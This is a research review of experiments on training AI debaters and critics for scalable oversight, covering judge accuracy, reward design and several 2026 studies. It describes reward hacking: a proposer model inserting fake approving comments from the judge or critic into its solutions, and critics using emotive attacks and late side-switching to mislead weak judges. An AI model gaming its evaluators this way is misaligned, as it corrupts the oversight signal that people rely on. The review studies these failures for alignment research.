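There is stronger evidence that debate's peak is higher at all. Kenton and colleagues put the probability at 99.87%, based on three baseline runs and four debate runs, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

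What happened after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Training the baseline for too long would lower its accuracy, and someone without an answer key could not detect the drop from the rewards. The stopping point mattered much less with debate.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly Alice would have hacked the judge at the lower learning rate. Slower training probably doesn't fully explain the stability, because the late behaviour also differed in kind.

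### What the model learned to write

In the baseline, Alice learned to include fake comments from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't taking part, in her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed.

One problem concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 had yet to arrive and would be typed first, which gives 128 orders. The correct total is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the other letters have been typed. Alice's solution also included imaginary remarks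 in which Bob could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge repeated her steps and accepted the answer.

Over the baseline run, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it came to check solutions more superficially. The judge's parameters never changed and it had no memory of earlier solutions, so the change came from what Alice wrote. Kosoy worried about a similar decline with a different cause, in which a judge gets used to good answers and stops examining them.

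With Bob present, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. Alice's late solutions no longer showed most of these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. In one debate, she minimised an expression by using a supposed minimum value for a certain sum. Bob pointed out, within his 100 words, that no real numbers produce that value, and the judge ruled against her. In another, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

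The eight votes may partly explain why Bob conceded less and less as training went on. When Alice is right, Bob earns nothing by confirming her solution if the judge then accepts it unanimously, but he earns 0.125 if a quibble wins him a single vote. If training compares several of his critiques of the same solution, even that small reward makes quibbling more likely. The incentive remains as Alice improves, because she gives him more correct solutions to quibble with.

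Debate also depended on the word limits described earlier. Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he exceeded his limit, although his hidden reasoning could be as long as he liked. Kenton and colleagues report that without limits, Bob hacked the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They think he has a natural advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution, while she has to prepare for any critique he might write. With a limit of 150 words, he was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers expect judge hacking to be the usual result of debate training unless something restrains the players, and a concurrent experiment on similar problems found that the hacking got worse.

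### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To see whether debate helps more when the judge knows less, the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve the problems itself and had to rely on the players.

With this judge, debate did better than the baseline, and debate with a rebuttal from Alice did best, both in accuracy and in how well the MCC held up. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. In preliminary trials with the standard judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

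The weakened judge's MCC with a rebuttal started lower than the standard judge's without one, but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a lower MCC does slow learning. This is plausible because the gradient from a poor judge whose errors don't grow still pushes Alice towards right answers, only more slowly, while the gradient from a good judge that she is learning to fool may soon stop doing so.

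The arguments got worse. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming she had misread the problem. In her rebuttals, Alice used capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal. The researchers call this only a tentative point in favour of more turns, because they had hoped both players would argue differently.

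### Starting from deliberately wrong answers

In another test, Alice was prompted to give a convincing but incorrect answer. In both the baseline and debate, her accuracy started much lower but peaked at a level similar to a normally prompted model's. With the standard judge, accuracy again held up better in debate than in the baseline.

Here the feedback could correct a model that was usually wrong, but the conditions were favourable. Alice could already solve many of the problems, and her instructions were to work out the correct answer privately before choosing a false one. Her solutions sometimes even mentioned that she was supposed to be wrong. To get more reward, she only had to ignore an instruction. A model that rarely produces the right answer because it can't find it faces a much harder exploration problem.

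The researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. He kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts worse, but Alice reached roughly the same peak accuracy. This supports their view that Alice can learn even if Bob is dishonest.

### Draws, fixed critics and paired solutions

The tie-rule arithmetic may explain why the preliminary trials with draws did no better than the baseline. A critic that can safely agree will not raise moderate doubts. But the researchers give few details of these trials, so this is only a guess.

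Training Alice with a fixed critic also failed to improve on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside her. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are still a fixed source of reward, and the researchers suspect that a model trained hard enough against any such source will find its flaws.

None of the experiments used the two-answer game. The closest one had no debate. The judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem, and the one it chose as better got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool, but Alice hacked this judge faster than the baseline judge.

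This happens partly because the two solutions are often both right or both wrong. If Alice is right 73% of the time, at most about 40% of pairs contain one right and one wrong solution. In the other pairs, the judge still has to choose a winner, and that choice can only reward something other than a correct final answer, such as confidence or presentation. As Alice's accuracy rises further, such choices make up more and more of the feedback. A two-answer debate whose judge must always pick a winner would have the same problem, unless the arguments kept the judge's attention on correctness.

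### A critic rewarded for the truth

Bob improved only slowly when the researchers used the answer key to reward him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. As an example of noise, if a good critique wins each vote with probability 0.6 and a mediocre one with probability 0.5, then with eight votes each, the good critique wins more votes only about two times in three, counting ties as half. A stubborn judge would vote the same way whatever Bob wrote, so both critiques would earn the same reward. More votes would reduce the noise but wouldn't help with stubbornness.

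*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers some outside evidence for stubbornness. It accounts for what judges believed before a debate, to separate the effect of the arguments from what the judges already knew. Human judges corrected their mistakes, but the weaker models did not. The study doesn't train debaters, so it can't show what held Bob back.

The rules of the game may also make Bob's task harder. The judge decides whether Alice's *final answer* is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So when Bob exposes a mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the mistake matters. This removes part of debate's supposed advantage, that checking one disputed step is easier than doing the whole task. The study therefore measured only final answers, not the quality of the reasoning.

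### Why did accuracy stop rising?

Debate's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training run, roughly 2.6 points below the reference. To check whether the players were still changing, Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob play opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through the run, and Bob until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

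This result is mildly reassuring about the forgetting cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. But the opponents were taken from points only 5% of the run earlier or later. If Alice had forgotten how to withstand a kind of critique that Bob used near the start, this test might not have shown it.

The researchers say they can't explain the plateau. Fading feedback is one possible explanation, because by then Alice may have been solving some problems almost every time and others almost never, and neither kind gives her much to learn from. The plateau can't be specific to debate, since accuracy also levelled off with the answer key. Most of the remaining errors would probably have persisted even if the judge's verdicts had been perfect.

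The last 2.6 points could have several causes. The judge was still making mistakes, the word limits stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors, and one set of parameters had to learn both roles. Separating these from fading feedback would require knowing how often all of Alice's solutions to a problem received the same reward, which the study doesn't report.

Another result suggests that the judge's verdicts may reward tricks for longer than mathematical skill. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded using the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the signal for correct answers can run out on one problem after another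 while a trick that works on all of them keeps earning rewards. Debate helps by giving Bob a reason to attack the trick, if he can explain what is wrong with it.

Competition mathematics is a favourable test of the judge's signal because a judge can check much of the work against firm rules. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to recognise on tasks without an objective answer. They want to try such tasks next, perhaps replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is not involved in training.

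The model was also still wrong about a quarter of the time when it stopped improving, so the experiment provides little evidence about training close to an honest equilibrium. The judge in the first row of the table accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If Alice were right 99% of the time instead of 75%, this judge's MCC would fall from 0.52 to 0.16 without any hacking, because there would be so few wrong answers to reject.

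## How have other debate experiments stalled or gone wrong?

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. An attempt the year before had found no significant gain. Later experiments have run into three problems. Debaters may agree so much that the judge has nothing to decide, a debater may learn to fool the judge, or a critic may add nothing the judge can use.

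### Two debaters with the same solution

In 2026, a small research team set out to train debaters on mathematics problems. They didn't want to assign sides, so each debater wrote its own solution, but the two were often essentially the same. The debaters then agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued about superficial or irrelevant details, so the team switched to a proposer-critic game.

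This looks like the early agreement that Demski predicted in 2020. The team doesn't say how often it happened or how often the shared solution was right, so it is hard to tell how much useful feedback the debaters would have lost. The arguments over details also fit the earlier analysis, since debaters who give the same answer have to compete on something else.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), report that they abandoned two-answer debate early for a related reason. If the judge scores each debater only on its final answer, neither has an incentive to engage with the other's argument. The judge then gets two solutions with no debate about them, even when they differ.

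They now use a proposer-critic game in which the critic may agree with the proposer. In the training they plan, a disagreement produces a winner and a loser as usual, while agreement earns nothing unless both debaters are wrong, in which case both lose reward. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss or a shared mistake is worth −1, and the judge decides whether the solution is wrong. If the critic expects the judge to reject the solution with probability *w*, objecting earns 2*w* − 1 on average and agreeing earns −*w*. The critic therefore objects when *w* is above 1/3, whereas it would need *w* above 1/2 if agreement always earned nothing. With a judge who is right 90% of the time, it would object once it saw a 29% chance of an error, instead of 50%. But this only works if the judge is willing to reject a solution that both debaters endorse.

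### A critic that fools the judge

The mathematics team trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of two debate formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word. For comparison, the team trained proposers without a critic, using either the judge's verdict on the solution alone or an answer key.

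The team ran each setting once. Accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and with the weak judge, both debate formats did better than the judge alone but worse than the answer key. When the team used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

But the judge got worse while the proposer improved. After the first 50 training steps of the longer debate, the weak judge's verdicts matched the answer key much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then switch sides in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge got worse in the same way,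 but more slowly.

The team blames the game's rules, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution and always speaks last. They suggest heavily penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or making closing statements simultaneous, but they don't know whether these changes would solve the problem or lead to subtler failures. Kenton and colleagues restrained a similar critic with limits of 50 to 150 words, whereas each turn here could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

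The proposer kept improving with such a judge, probably because training scored each attempt against the average of its group, much as GRPO does. Each group consisted of eight debates on the same problem, with a new solution in each. A solution that scored above the average became more likely, even if the judge rejected most solutions.

Suppose that six of the eight solutions are right, and that an acceptance pays 1 and a rejection 0. With invented acceptance rates, the average results are:

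| Judge | Accepts right | Accepts wrong | Reward above average, right | Reward above average, wrong | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 82% | +0.02 | −0.06 | 36% |
| Hostile | 10% | 2% | +0.02 | −0.06 | 51% |
| Almost always rejects | 1% | 0.2% | +0.002 | −0.006 | 94% |

The lenient and hostile judges push the proposer towards right answers equally hard because the gap between acceptance rates is the same for both. In the last row, the critic wins nearly every debate and the proposer learns nothing from most groups. This run didn't stall, but a longer one therefore could have. According to the team's cost estimate, a run took about 100 steps.

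The same grouping makes the critic's feedback noisier. The critic's eight critiques each address a different solution, so a critique of a wrong solution will tend to score above average regardless of its quality. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by comparing several critiques of the same solution.

The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence for debate, because the team ran each setting only once and put more work into the debate prompts than the judge-only prompts. The evidence that the critic learned to mislead is stronger, because this happened with both judges and the team read the transcripts.

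### Prover-estimator training that barely moved

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a version of prover-estimator debate, which is designed to prevent arguments whose flaws nobody can find. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover claimed that an answer was correct, and the two players then worked down through the subclaims, much as in the original game. At the end, larger commercial models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) checked the remaining claim several times and took a majority vote.

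The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The estimator's reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimator's probability and the truth (1 or 0). The prover received more reward for picking subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for splits that led to correct answers. Guan and Hou trained it with GRPO, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

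Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved from the original model's, remained almost flat. Larger versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

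An estimator that always says 50% adds nothing as a critic, because it gives the same response to true and false claims. Guan and Hou describe this outcome as a collapse into uninformative equilibria, but it probably isn't an equilibrium. Under the original rules, a prover that could identify a single true subclaim could call 50% too low and gain half a point when the judge confirmed the subclaim. The flat divergence suggests that the prover never learned to look for such gains.

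The experiment didn't meet the theory's conditions either. Stability failed because the subclaims were often irrelevant to the conclusion. Provability requires correct answers to the subclaims, which are hard for a 1-billion-parameter model to produce from a long passage. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, so it was probably far from a best response.

The experiment also departed from the theory in the estimator's reward, which in the theory is the exact opposite of the prover's. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover's payoff should fall below a known threshold when the debaters can't split their arguments into well-supported subclaims that they can answer. So a low payoff in this experiment is roughly what the theory predicts, but the exact threshold doesn't apply because the rewards differed.

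Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence can't settle this. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contained 20 updates. The largest model trained for four days and completed 120 iterations, or 24 updates. They also kept the debates shallow to save money and didn't test for hidden flaws. The experiment does illustrate how noise builds up. Incoherent subclaims are hard to check, which makes the verdicts on them unreliable. As a result, the estimator learns slowly and gives the prover little to exploit. Guan and Hou recommend fixing these problems in order, starting with claims that a program can check and then training the estimator alone before it plays against the prover.

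### Does the critic need to be optimised?

Training both players is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper substitute in 2026. Instead of changing a model's parameters, they generated many outputs and selected those that won. This is best-of-*n* selection. If there are *N* solutions in the pool and a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom by the judge's score, the chance that it is the best of *n* random draws (with repeats allowed) is

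(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution is selected about 18% of the time, and the selected solution is nearly always in the top half.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct. Arcadia could then optimise the proposer, the critic or the rebuttal separately. The main experiment covered 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

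When Arcadia optimised the proposer against the judge alone, the programming solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critique lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. A critique helped on the Lean proofs too. Arcadia also gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so its benefit there didn't come only from more text. On Lean, extra thinking worked better than debate, and a rebuttal reduced accuracy while increasing the proposer's win rate.

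Optimising the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same proposer accuracy as using ordinary critiques, and choosing the best rebuttals also made little difference. The stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, where it found an input on which the program failed. On another question it couldn't find such an input, and optimising it lowered accuracy.

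One of the successful critiques shows how little a judge may check. The proposer gave a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree with several arms. In the simplest case, with two arms, the walker starts in the middle and must reach both ends. The formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge lowered that chance to zero. The correct value is 5, because reaching the first end takes one step and reaching the second takes four more on average. The second critic was right to reject the formula, but both critics had miscalculated the value.

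In a follow-up, a member of the project separated two effects of having more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved the proposer a lot, but picking the harshest critique helped very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. In the main result, even the critic described as unoptimised benefits from averaging over a pool of 50 critiques, while in ordinary debate training each solution may face only one. Part of the critic's apparent benefit may therefore come from a less noisy reward.

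The findings also seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who saw no improvement from a fixed critic. Both could be true, because choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than a long training run does, and it can't reward a trick that works on every question. Arcadia suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. If so, a trained critic would matter most late in training, which their method doesn't reach. Their sample was also too small to detect modest benefits.

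### When can a weaker judge use a critic?

Elasky and his co-authors studied how a critic helps a judge when neither is trained. In their first report, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. A more obvious test, whether the debater was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, did not predict when debate would help. The debater met this condition in every pairing, but debate did not help when the judge could recognise correct solutions equally well.

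The later version added mathematics, for a total of eight combinations. The table uses macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. (A judge that accepts everything scores badly. In one case it was right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.)

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Full debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
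| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
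| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes for debate, including gpt-oss on mathematics, because they compare debate with consultancy, where the proposer argues at length for its own solution and nobody replies. Consultancy lowered the gpt-oss judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only brought it back up. For training, the more natural baseline is a judge that reads only the solution, and debate clearly improved on that baseline in four cases.

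Julian Michael, who co-wrote the 2024 self-play experiment, objected that macro-F1 may favour debate only because debate makes the judge accept and reject more evenly. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating Youden's J, the rate at which the judge accepts right solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This difference is the *a* − *b* in *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), the formula for the proposer's learning signal. All five of their successes held up on this measure. For the larger Qwen pair on code, J was about 29 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, which would roughly mean a correspondingly stronger signal at any given *p*.

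It is less clear whether the judge made its own assessments. In the successful pairings, its score was within three points of the critic's, as if it had copied the critic. With the larger Qwen critic, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall fell by 34 and 25 points in the other two pairs for which Elasky and colleagues give figures. Some of the drop is because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but the researchers think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping".

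That seems to conflict with their first report, where the same judge checked the solution in 98% of the debates reviewed. But this rate covers only correct verdicts, so it doesn't show what the judge did when the critic misled it. The weaker judges often failed to check the solution even when their verdicts were correct. With the gpt-oss pair on code, the checking rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate.

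The critics in these experiments could agree with the proposer and were not trained to win. Michael described the set-up as a scaffolded grader, not adversarial debate. Even a weak judge can give a useful reward if it copies an honest critic. Once training rewards the critic for rejections, a judge that copies it lets it do what the critic in the MATH experiment did.

Late in training, the critic may be much better than the judge overall but have little advantage at spotting the mistakes that remain. In self-play the critic is a copy of the proposer, so it often can't see those mistakes either. Elasky and colleagues' critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, not by inventing objections to right ones. A better judge can help more with such mistakes than a longer argument can, and their debates gained nothing from rebuttals. In the successful pairings of the first report, the judge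 reached the same verdict from the critic's opening statement alone as from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

### Human judges and model judges

People and models may use debates differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested both as judges on statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

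About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. After a debate, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After hearing from a single expert assigned to one side, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change. Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes, but with only about 100 people in each condition, the final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing and would be a noisy reward for training.

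Without any planted beliefs, the model judges began with much higher scores and had mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 isn't statistically significant, but the one for Gemma is. Gemma could already answer many of the questions, but reading two stronger models argue led it to abandon correct answers, and it did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, which the human judges needed and the model judges mostly didn't.

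Adding judges improved human judgments more than model judgments. The accuracy of human groups, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. In three-judge panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Running the same judge several times to reduce noise will therefore probably repeat its systematic mistakes.

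Another way to filter out bad verdicts is to keep only those the judge is confident in. Human judgements with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were 74.0% accurate, compared with 61.3% overall. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgements. Training only on confident verdicts would make the feedback more reliable, but when disagreements are already rare, it would discard much of the feedback that remains.

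The researchers also consider whether debate works best when the debaters are only moderately stronger than the judge, as earlier work had suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to gain from them, and Gemma too far behind to evaluate what they write. If so, a training run with a fixed judge could start in the useful range and leave it as the debaters improve. The evidence is thin, because human judges presumably had the widest gap and still benefited, and the researchers never varied the gap separately from other differences between judges.

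### When the debaters may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite of assigning sides. They paired two strong models and kept 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly. The models look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, a model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

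The judges were right 62.1% of the time under this protocol, 57.0% after reading two independent arguments with no interaction, and 49.2% after a debate with fixed positions. So on these questions the back-and-forth in the debate made the judges less accurate, perhaps because they couldn't follow it. But always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, which is better than any of the protocols.

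Collaboration's advantage depended on how weak the judge was. With one pair of models, collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. In a debate, the judge has to decide between two capable opponents, while in a collaboration it mostly has to accept the conclusion the two models reached together. Debaters improve during training and the judge usually doesn't, so late training looks more like the cases in which debate did badly.

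Collaboration helps a weak judge by leaving it almost nothing to decide. The judge's accuracy is roughly

(share of discussions ending in agreement on the right answer) + (share ending in disagreement) × (judge's chance of choosing correctly)

The models agreed in at least 96% of discussions on every set of questions. When they agreed, GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of the questions ended in what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, where both models settle on the wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right answer.

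Jiang and colleagues didn't train the models and assume they are honest. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, the models would get almost exactly the same reward for agreeing on the wrong answer as for agreeing on the right one. The penalty that Elasky and colleagues plan for shared mistakes would also rarely apply with such a judge, unless an answer key replaced its verdict.
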